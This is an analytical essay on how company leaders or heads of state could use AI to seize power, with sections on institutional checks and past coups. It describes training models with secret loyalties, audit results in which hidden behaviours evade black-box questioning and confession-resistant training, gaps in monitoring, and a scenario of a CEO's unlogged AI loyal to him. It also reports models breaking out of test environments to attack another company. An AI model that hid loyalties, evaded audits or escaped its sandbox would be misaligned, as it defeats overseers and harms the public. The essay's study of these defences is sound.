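Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they hold some abilities back. Anthropic gave its powerful Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group. It later released a successor for general use but made it give worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. There are good safety reasons for such limits, but they leave the company with better help on AI research than its customers have, which could widen its lead.

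This gives the company an advantage, but does not yet give its leader a personal one. Researchers and engineers use the internal models too, and they would notice if the chief executive suddenly had something much better. The chief executive would have exclusive access only if those employees lost theirs.

Forethought thinks a chief executive could gain exclusive access to the strongest models for ordinary reasons. As models become more dangerous, security rules may keep most employees away from the strongest ones, while the chief executive exempts himself and asks for a version without safeguards or monitoring. He could say he needs it to be productive or to reduce the company's legal liability. Meanwhile, AI takes over the jobs of researchers who would otherwise need access and might have witnessed what he was doing. His own job is likely to be among the last automated. A board or a determined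 group of employees might still stop him.

People already review very little of what AI does inside these companies. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI activity a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50. The researchers worry mainly about AI that misbehaves without being told to, but the lack of human review would also help a chief executive with bad intentions.

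But the leader would have to tell the AI what he wanted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sensibly suggests that defenders concentrate on messages from people to AI researchers, because these are far fewer and easier to understand than the AI's own work. This helps only if the leader's messages go into the same logs as everyone else's and someone he can't fire reads them.

Outsiders can't currently verify much of this. The evaluator METR examined how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic, in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date. But the published version omitted most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped halfway through. Companies have commercial secrets to protect, so this isn't evidence of a plot, but the same secrecy would help a leader who did have something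 to hide.

### Hiding a loyalty in systems that the state adopts

A company leader can't publicly ask for an army that obeys him, so the loyalty has to be secret. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A narrowly loyal model might insert one particular software flaw when given a password. A broadly loyal model would be much more useful for seizing a country, because it would look for opportunities to help its master in everything it did and use its own judgement about how to take them.

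A publicly released AI model has already shown behaviour a little like loyalty to its owner. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. Users noticed the behaviour quickly, and it was nowhere near a plan to take power, but it suggests that a model can favour its owner without anyone having announced it.

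A serious attempt would probably have to wait for better AI. Davidson argues in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Inserting a sophisticated loyalty today would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal the plan.

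### Whether auditors could find it

Researchers study detection by giving models hidden aims and asking auditors to find them. In an early experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2025, some teams trained the models and others investigated them with different amounts of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that in that experiment, asking a model about its aims failed under realistic conditions, but tools that analyse a model's internal workings could recover them.

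Lamerton and Roger then built the first models with narrow secret loyalties to a person, training three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. With other users, it behaved like a normal assistant. The researchers tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation alone, with 30 attempts for each method and model. None worked until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the highest success rate was 17%, and most were far lower.

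Checking the training data worked better. An inexpensive AI monitor read 100 examples from each training set and rated how worrying they were. In the set where 12.5% of the examples came from the attack, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were from the attack. In the set where about 3% came from the attack, three got the highest rating, and one was from the attack. These counts are small, but finding one such example is enough to start an investigation.

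An outside auditor who can only talk to the model is therefore not much of a threat to a company leader, but an auditor with the training records could be a serious one. The leader has more control over those records than an outsider or junior employee would. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that harmless-looking data can carry hidden traits, so reading the records may not be enough. But Lamerton and Roger tested a very narrow loyalty. A model that was always looking for ways to help its master would have many more chances to reveal its loyalty, and researchers don't yet know whether present methods can produce such a model.

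Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the models' internal workings did worse than that, partly because the investigator often failed to use their results well.

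The investigator was a small model, so a better one might do well on the same test. But success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. When a model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool still succeeded 82.6% of the time after the more thorough of two kinds of training against confession. The best tools helped only modestly with models that had learned it from example conversations, and the gains largely disappeared after the same training. Someone planning to take over a country would presumably train on example conversations, because the behaviour would be harder to detect.

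In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues published a more promising method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They briefly train a model on examples of the behaviour they suspect, letting only a small fraction of the model's adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They then divide the model's score after this limited training by its score after unrestricted training, so a result near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well.

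They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers free to change, the ratio for this habit was 0.64. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had not found in the model. The method also separated seven of the AuditBench models from an ordinary one. But none of those seven was loyal to a person or a country, and nobody has yet tried the method in a realistic audit. An auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but does have to guess roughly what the behaviour is.

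Auditors may find it easier to guess a secret loyalty than most other hidden aims, because a limited number of people are in a position to want one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Testing 25 suspects under 200 different conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations, which is a huge job for two researchers but manageable for a government. Testing 2,000 suspects would take eight million. The company's chief executive would be near the top of any sensible list, but Lamerton and Roger found that having the right name doesn't guarantee that the test will work.

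### Keeping the secret for years

A leader whose model passed one audit could still be caught later. On AXRP, Davidson described a company that trains a loyal model and isn't caught until five years later, when someone invents a better test and runs it on a stored copy. Kane and colleagues' method shows how this might happen, since anyone who still had a suitable model from 2024 could now examine it in a way that nobody could at the time. The leader would therefore have to control every copy, the training records, and the employees with access to good analysis tools, without knowing in advance which of these would expose him. Davidson thinks an honest adviser might keep telling the leader that he could get caught for most of a period of very rapid AI progress.

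The loyalty also has to survive later training, because companies keep updating their models after release. A leader who has corrupted one company's AI is unlikely to have corrupted its competitors' too, so a government could also guard against secret loyalty by having models from different suppliers check each other. Davidson suggests that one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's has the power to shut it down.

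Military hardware is a separate problem because Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to operate the drones and tanks. The loyal model would have to help design those systems so that one person controlled them all. Contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces already worry that Chinese spies inside AI companies might tamper with what they buy. Davidson thinks it might not be possible to gain control of the hardware this way.

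If one company's AI is far better than any other, it may design most of the military's systems and, if rushed, reuse the same software in many of them. Forethought points out that a few shared weaknesses could then be enough to compromise the majority. The leader also doesn't need to control every system, since a loyal minority can win if the other machines stay passive. But both arguments are strongest when one company has a very large lead. With two or three suppliers of similar quality, buyers can compare designs and mix systems, and secret loyalty looks too risky for anyone who isn't reckless.

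### Building up industry and robots in private

A company leader could try to build his own force instead of depending on the army's purchases. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, then office work and finally physical work. It replaces all its employees, produces years' worth of inventions in months and raises trillions of dollars, much of which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build a fleet of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

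No part of this plan has to pass a military audit, and most of it can be done openly, because building factories is legal and governments generally welcome it. The leader only has to conceal what he might eventually do with the factories, and he may not decide that until the government threatens his company. By then the country may depend on the company's goods and taxes, which would make ministers slow to act.

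But this route requires much more from the technology. Better software can spread in a day, while a factory needs land, electricity, machine tools and raw materials. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But it accepts that building robots that match people at all tasks still requires significant technical progress. AI that is very good at design would shorten the work but not eliminate it.

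Unlike the state, the company also starts without an army. A government could inspect the factories, limit who develops weapons or take over the company long before the drones existed. The plan would succeed only if the government waited too long, perhaps because it underestimated how quickly a robot factory can change what it makes. This seems the least likely of the three methods for the next few years, but it would become more plausible if robots began building most other robots.

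### Becoming the power behind an elected leader

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, described a quieter method. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* follows the head of OpenBrain, a fictional company. In July 2027 the company has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, and AI does most of its research. The chief executive believes in a grand future for humanity and fears that the government will panic and push him aside. He has a private AI model that refuses no requests and keeps no logs. In August he gets past the company's oversight with help from a few compliant employees, and the AI trains the next model to serve him.

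The president then creates an oversight committee, as many people would recommend, and the chief executive loses his special access. This comes too late, because the AI that the committee supervises is already loyal to him and makes the next model loyal as well. In early 2028 the committee, which takes advice from that AI, persuades the president to combine the country's computing power in a single project. Suspicious rival chief executives insist on an audit, but the AI is by now so much more capable than the auditors that their tests find nothing wrong.

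After that the AI spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It advises everyone but gives the chief executive better advice, and it promotes flattering stories about him on social media. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. By then he could use hidden flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons to stage a coup, but instead he replaces the president's other advisers with loyalists. Foreign diplomats learn to negotiate with him before they meet the president.

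There is some evidence that AI could steer people in this way. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they were helping chose that option 86% of the time. A president making an important decision has other advisers and more reason to be careful than the trial's volunteers, but those advisers would protect him less if they all consulted the same AI.

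The scenario assumes that developers can reliably give AI the goals they want, and that checking an AI's goals is harder, so nobody catches the plot. It also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive wants power enough to take it when he gets the chance. The AI Futures Project doesn't treat these as safe assumptions, and says the first might very well be false. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20% if AI doesn't take over on its own.

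OpenBrain's "commanding" lead in the story is only three to six months over its American rivals, who don't seem far behind by today's standards. That gap matters because AI research is moving extremely fast by then. The close race of late 2026 is therefore less reassuring than it looks, although the outcome in the story also depends on the government giving OpenBrain its rivals' computers. If the president had refused, the rivals could have kept developing models able to examine OpenBrain's.

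The first two assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, its developer would struggle to be sure it has the right ones. The chief executive in the story can't inspect the AI's goals either, so he might be putting a misaligned AI in power.

Davidson's partial answer is that checking may be hard for outsiders but easier for the company, which could have better tests than any auditor and could watch the model throughout its training. This makes the two assumptions compatible, but it also means the plot works in fewer circumstances. The company's tests have to be good enough to reassure the leader, the outsiders' tests have to be much worse, and everyone inside who can run the good tests has to be unwilling to share the results. A law that gave independent auditors the same access as the company would remove much of the company's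 advantage.

The plot also needs alignment to be fairly easy. The AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive would be less likely to seize power if alignment proved so difficult that the government had to slow development down and supervise the work, because officials would be watching the company before it had an AI capable enough to help him.

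## Who inside each institution can stop its leader

In the OpenBrain scenario, the chief executive gets past his company's oversight with help from a few compliant employees. A real chief executive would face a board, shareholders, perhaps a safety committee, and staff who could quit or speak out. A president faces voters, a legislature, courts, and officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

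Some people who can stop a leader hold a formal power, such as a director's vote to dismiss the chief executive. Others do work the leader needs and can refuse to do it, but refusing is no threat once AI does that work instead. Formal powers also depend on people who carry out decisions, even though AI can't cast a director's or senator's vote. When a board dismisses a chief executive, an administrator has to cancel his passwords, and when a court orders a president to stop, officials have to obey the court.

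### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. On paper, few chief executives were easier to remove, because a nonprofit board controlled the company and neither investors nor staff could vote on its members.

Four of the six directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had assembled seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the New Yorker's account of the affair, Sutskever was frightened enough of Altman to send the pages to the board as disappearing messages. The board told the public almost nothing about its reasons.

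Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", spending more than twelve hours a day on calls. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter too. Many employees also had money at stake because the dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Four days after dismissing Altman, the company announced his return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

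The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it could not run the company without its staff. The employees' refusal to cooperate decided the outcome in his favour. This should worry anyone who expects employees to stop a chief executive from seizing power, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff would have followed Altman into a coup. They were defending their employer, and often their savings, in a dispute that nobody had explained to them.

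Automation would change a contest like the one between OpenAI's board and Sam Altman. If AI had been doing nine-tenths of the staff's work, a mass resignation would have harmed the company much less, and the board could have held out for longer. But the board would also have needed control of the AI. If the systems had kept following orders from Altman's account until someone changed the settings, the few administrators able to change them would have decided who ran OpenAI. A company can settle in advance whose instructions its AI should follow in its model specification, the document that describes how the AI should behave. The board's vote would then have much more force, provided the chief executive couldn't rewrite the document.

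### Who controls the companies now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the corporation but can appoint and remove every director. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Altman took no shares in the new company, so he still can't outvote anybody.

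But the people who could dismiss him are close to the business. In January 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

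Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, divides control between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders, through Founder LLC, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote, so any four of them can decide how the whole block votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

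Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three allies among the founders to win a shareholder vote, but winning would not protect him from the trust's four directors. The trust can't dismiss him itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it could keep replacing directors until it had four who would. This power seriously limits him if the trustees are independent. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Amodei's sister Daniela is president of the company and chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic used an exemption to put her there, according to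 The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Founders dominate the other three companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through special shares, but neither has a majority alone. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes and is both chief executive and chairman. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could replace them. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, until it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Elon Musk is in a similar position to Zuckerberg at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, because the company's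 recent stock market listing concentrated power with him.

Altman and Amodei could be fired by directors they don't choose, but in practice Zuckerberg and Musk could not. Shareholders can also refuse to put in more money, which gives them leverage while frontier AI costs more than most companies can earn from it. They would lose that leverage if AI made a company rich enough not to need their money.

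### Committees and controls that might bind an executive

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The committee acts late in the process, after Altman or someone he designates has made the first decision on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders may reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to the committee's oversight. Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, but Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear on who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

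A chief executive plotting to seize power could use a model himself without releasing it, so a committee that decides on releases would have no chance to object. *AI Behind Closed Doors* therefore proposes rules on who may use a company's internal systems and for what, with a technical team to enforce them and a separate board to supervise. Forethought adds that the security around models without safeguards must also work against senior executives.

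OpenAI has introduced controls roughly like these, though for another purpose. In July 2026, its models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must now pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it. The company monitors most internal use, including all use in which a model can operate tools. It may not monitor some conversations without tools, and a plotter could get strategic advice from those alone.

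*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a second system, Control Room, which acts on individual research jobs. Every research job that uses AI agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the job is safe. Control Room gives the job an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number before producing any output. If a monitor cancels the job, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs stop.

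This check would still apply if no engineer refused an order, or if AI replaced the engineers, because a chief executive would still need an approved safety case or a way to alter Control Room. But the people who approve the cases and maintain the software work for Altman. OpenAI also built the system to catch AI that misbehaves, and a model loyal to its chief executive might not count as misbehaving. Control Room would bind him only if approvals and code changes required the consent of someone he can't dismiss, such as a member of the foundation's safety committee.

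Permanent records would help too. In September OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim was to prevent AI agents from hiding what they had done, but an executive could not erase such a record either. The recommendation covers only one stage of training, not what staff do with finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers internal use only when the risk comes from getting round oversight.

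On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. They can see some of the company's source code, training data and unreleased models, and talk to its researchers. The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

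Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could pass, because it might be doing what its developer intended. The assessors might still notice something odd in the training data, where hidden loyalties have been easiest to find.

### Employees who refuse or report

When an AI company's leader controls the board, employees are probably the main internal obstacle, at least while the leader needs their help to make the company's AI secretly loyal to him.

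Executives don't always act on employees' warnings. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly, according to a New York Times investigation published in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says that it has internal channels for safety reports and takes concerns seriously. In October, Koch, whose organisation helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the dangers of self-policing.

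California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities or to a manager who can act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with any officer or director it accuses, including the chief executive.

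But the Act mainly protects reports about "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a specified danger, such as biological weapons or AI escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. An engineer whose boss asks them to give a model a hidden loyalty would struggle to show that the request meets this definition. California's older whistleblower law covers suspected lawbreaking in general, but planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal. Widening the Act's definition to include attempts to plant hidden loyalties would close most of this gap.

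Whistleblower laws don't help if no human witnesses the wrongdoing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical rules as well, but managers object that this would harm productivity. The resulting system would insert a secret loyalty into other AI systems if someone asked. Forethought recommends training AI systems that do research to refuse such requests, and they could also report the requests to the board. The AI would then check the chief executive as the employees it replaced did, as long as the chief executive couldn't order a copy without the rule.

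### What can stop an American president

Unlike a company's majority shareholder, a first-term US president can be voted out after four years, and the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. The states run the elections through thousands of local offices, so a president has no single electoral authority to capture.

These arrangements still depend on people doing their jobs honestly. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to "find" 11,780 votes, and the secretary refused. If software checked the ballots and prepared the results, the fifty states would keep some of the protection that federalism gives now if they bought from several companies, but much less if they all used the same company's AI. Governors also command their own National Guard troops, although a president can take control of them in some circumstances.

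Congress can refuse money, investigate, pass laws over a veto and remove the president. Removal requires a majority of the House of Representatives to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate to convict. The Senate has never convicted a president, though in 1868 it came within one vote of convicting Andrew Johnson. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, ten short of the number needed. A president with 34 dependable senators is therefore safe from removal by impeachment. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can also declare a president unable to serve, but if he disputes it, keeping him from resuming his powers requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

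AI doesn't replace senators, so they could still vote to convict a president, but the conviction might not be enforced. Today, the Secret Service, the armed forces and the civil service would presumably start taking orders from the vice-president. AI systems that replaced them would do so only if their designers had made them obey whoever holds the office and given them a trusted way to establish who that is. If the systems had been made to obey a named person, they would keep obeying him after the Senate convicted him.

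Federal courts already depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders, because the marshals who do so work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Judges rely on officials' habit of obeying them, backed by the threat of fines or jail. The risk of being jailed for contempt gives an official a personal reason to refuse the president's order, but an AI system has no such reason. Court rulings would need to constrain it some other way, such as through a rule that it stops any activity a court has forbidden.

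Nearly all of these checks depend on soldiers and officials refusing orders, and that refusal is the check AI threatens most directly. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out plainly unlawful ones. Military AI could be designed to obey only lawful orders, though this is hard to do. Forethought proposes a cruder rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If five officers each had to authorise a fifth of the machines, a president would again need the support of several people. But he would need only a few loyal officers instead of thousands of loyal soldiers, and he can influence who gets the posts.

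### Presidential immunity and criminal law

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that former presidents have broad immunity from criminal prosecution. The immunity is absolute for acts within a president's core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons. For other official acts it is at least presumptive, and prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that a charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive's authority. Private acts get no immunity. Judges may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, which makes it harder to prosecute a former president for using lawful powers to stay in office.

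Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who organised a military coup to hold on to power. The majority thought such fears wildly exaggerated, but did not settle how the rule applies to military orders. A president who sent robots to close Congress would certainly argue that he was acting as commander-in-chief, and prosecutors couldn't use his motive to rebut this. The argument might fail, but courts would take a long time to resolve it, and would do so only after he had lost power.

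An order can be unlawful even if the president is immune from prosecution for giving it. Courts can still block it, Congress can impeach the president, and subordinates who carry it out, including generals, can go to prison. The president can pardon them for federal crimes, but they have to trust that the pardon will come. If machines carry out the order, there may be no subordinate to prosecute, so immunity protects a president more as the government automates.

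A company leader has neither immunity nor the power to pardon anyone. If he hacked military systems or used robots against Congress, prosecutors could charge him like any other citizen. Seditious conspiracy might not apply if his only accomplices were AIs, because American law requires two or more people, but one person can commit insurrection or computer crime alone. The larger difficulty is that much of his preparation could be legal and hidden until he no longer had to fear prosecutors. A friendly president could also pardon him.

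### A prime minister is easier to remove

A British prime minister can lose office much faster than a president. A simple majority in the House of Commons can bring down the government, and the governing party can replace its leader without an election. In July 2022 dozens of ministers and aides resigned within days, and Boris Johnson agreed to step down, less than three years after winning a large majority. Prime ministers also lack the immunity that American presidents have. Police had fined Johnson that April, while in office, for breaking lockdown rules.

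As long as the party stays loyal, though, a prime minister faces fewer obstacles. Parliament can change almost any law by a simple majority, British courts cannot strike down its Acts, and the country has no states with constitutionally protected powers. Courts can still rule against the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament, and Parliament met again the next day.

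The ministerial resignations of 2022 brought down Boris Johnson by showing that he was losing his own members of parliament, whose support he legally needed, not by halting the work of government. AI that ran every ministry would not have given him their votes. This check therefore depends less on labour than most, and more on whether members of parliament dare to act against a leader who can end their careers. A new prime minister would still need control of the state's AI systems.

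### The checks compared

| Check | What it depends on | Does it survive automation? |
|---|---|---|
| **Company leaders** | | |
| Dismissal by the board | Directors the leader doesn't choose, and control of the company's systems | The vote does. It takes effect only if the AI accepts the board's authority |
| Shareholder votes | The leader lacking a majority | Yes, but they offer little protection at Meta or SpaceX |
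| Special trust or foundation | Independent trustees and willing directors | Yes, with the same limit as the board |
| Safety committee | Knowing about internal use as well as releases | Yes, if it keeps its own sources of information |
| Technical controls and permanent records | Who can grant exceptions or change the software | Yes, if the leader can't do either alone |
| Refusal and whistleblowing by staff | People who do or witness the work | Mostly no, unless AI refuses and reports in their place |
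| Criminal law | Conduct that is illegal, discovered in time | Partly. Fewer accomplices means fewer witnesses |
| **Heads of state** | | |
| Elections | Honest counting and a real chance for rivals | The right to vote does. Honest counting depends on who controls the software |
| Federalism | States with their own officials and forces | Partly, if states don't all rely on the same AI |
| Impeachment | Two-thirds of the Senate, and people who enforce its verdict | The vote does. Enforcement needs machines that obey the office, not the person |
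| Vote of no confidence | A majority of members of parliament | The vote does, with the same limit on enforcement |
| Courts | Officials who obey rulings | Only weakly, unless government AI must obey them too |
| Criminal law | Prosecutable acts and, for US presidents, a way past immunity | Less than for company leaders, because subordinates were the easier people to prosecute |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | The leader needing their work | No, unless machines refuse unlawful orders or several people must authorise them |

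## What past seizures of power show

Political scientists have documented hundreds of attempts to take or keep power illegally since the Second World War. Soldiers and sitting leaders made nearly all of them, which suggests that heads of state pose the greater risk. But one of the main datasets defines these attempts in a way that excludes companies, and many attempts failed because people refused to cooperate.

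### Coups against a sitting leader

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged fourteen earlier lists and dropped about 800 events that they couldn't confirm or that didn't fit their definition. They count only attempts from inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and an attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By these rules there were 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts and Europe had 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, but Powell and Thyne added one in Niger in August 2026.

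The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 completed coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded 54% of the time if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are included. This matters for AI because a hidden loyalty in an AI system that auditors find before anyone uses it would count as a conspiracy, and most lists of coups would omit it.

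Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships, Timoneda notes, citing the Colpus dataset by John Chin, Joe Wright and David Carter. Established democracies rarely have them. An ordinary coup is mainly a threat to most heads of state rather than a way for them to gain power.

### Leaders who remove their own checks

Leaders already in office succeed much more often than other plotters. Chin and Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, and that more than four in five had succeeded. A third of the attempts came in the previous decade. Chin and Wright count only illegal acts, so they include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election but exclude Evo Morales of Bolivia, because the courts let him run for another term. Autocrats attempt self-coups more often. One count up to the start of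 2021 lists 110 attempts in autocracies and 38 in democracies.

Counts of self-coups differ, mostly because scholars define them differently. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 events that nearly qualified. Zhu's doctoral thesis counts only leaders who tried to stay in office past their original limit, by legal tricks or otherwise. There were 83 between 1945 and 2023, and 64 of them (77%) succeeded. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) also includes slow expansions of power in democracies and autocracies, and counts 495 takeovers by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019.

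Zhu argues that incumbents succeed so often because they already control money, courts and security forces, can move gradually, and can make their actions look lawful. But part of the gap probably comes from which attempts are counted. A president who sounds out his party about a third term and then drops the idea never appears in the data, so the leaders who do are mostly those who expected to win.

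Zhu's breakdown by method is more useful for thinking about AI. All ten leaders who abolished term limits succeeded, as did 26 of the 37 who made their own re-election legal. All three who refused to accept an election defeat failed. Three cases can't prove much, but the pattern makes sense. A leader who changes the constitution mainly needs votes from legislators or judges he already controls, whereas one who has lost an election needs officials and soldiers to keep obeying him after his legal authority ends. Obedient machines would remove his need for their cooperation.

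Backsliding is far more common than self-coups. The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. From these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and only 18 were becoming more democratic. In 2005, 12 were becoming more autocratic. The world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in 2025. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, although its scores for elections held steady.

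Most of those 44 cases aren't seizures of power. They include Britain and Italy, where voters can still dismiss the government. The ratings also depend on judgement, and experts who read the same alarming news might all err in the same direction. Still, many leaders are weakening the checks on their own offices without advanced AI.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his plans. His decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Police sealed off the Assembly and special forces stormed it, as *The Political Quarterly* recounts. Yoon had earlier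 politicised the security services, which helped create the conditions for the declaration, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025).

Under South Korea's constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. To keep it in force, Yoon had to stop 151 members from meeting and voting, and he had very little time.

He lost some of that time before his troops arrived. The officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell them what the flights were for. Meanwhile, the police let some members through the gates, and others, including the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the walls. Staff blocked the doors with furniture, and a crowd gathered outside.

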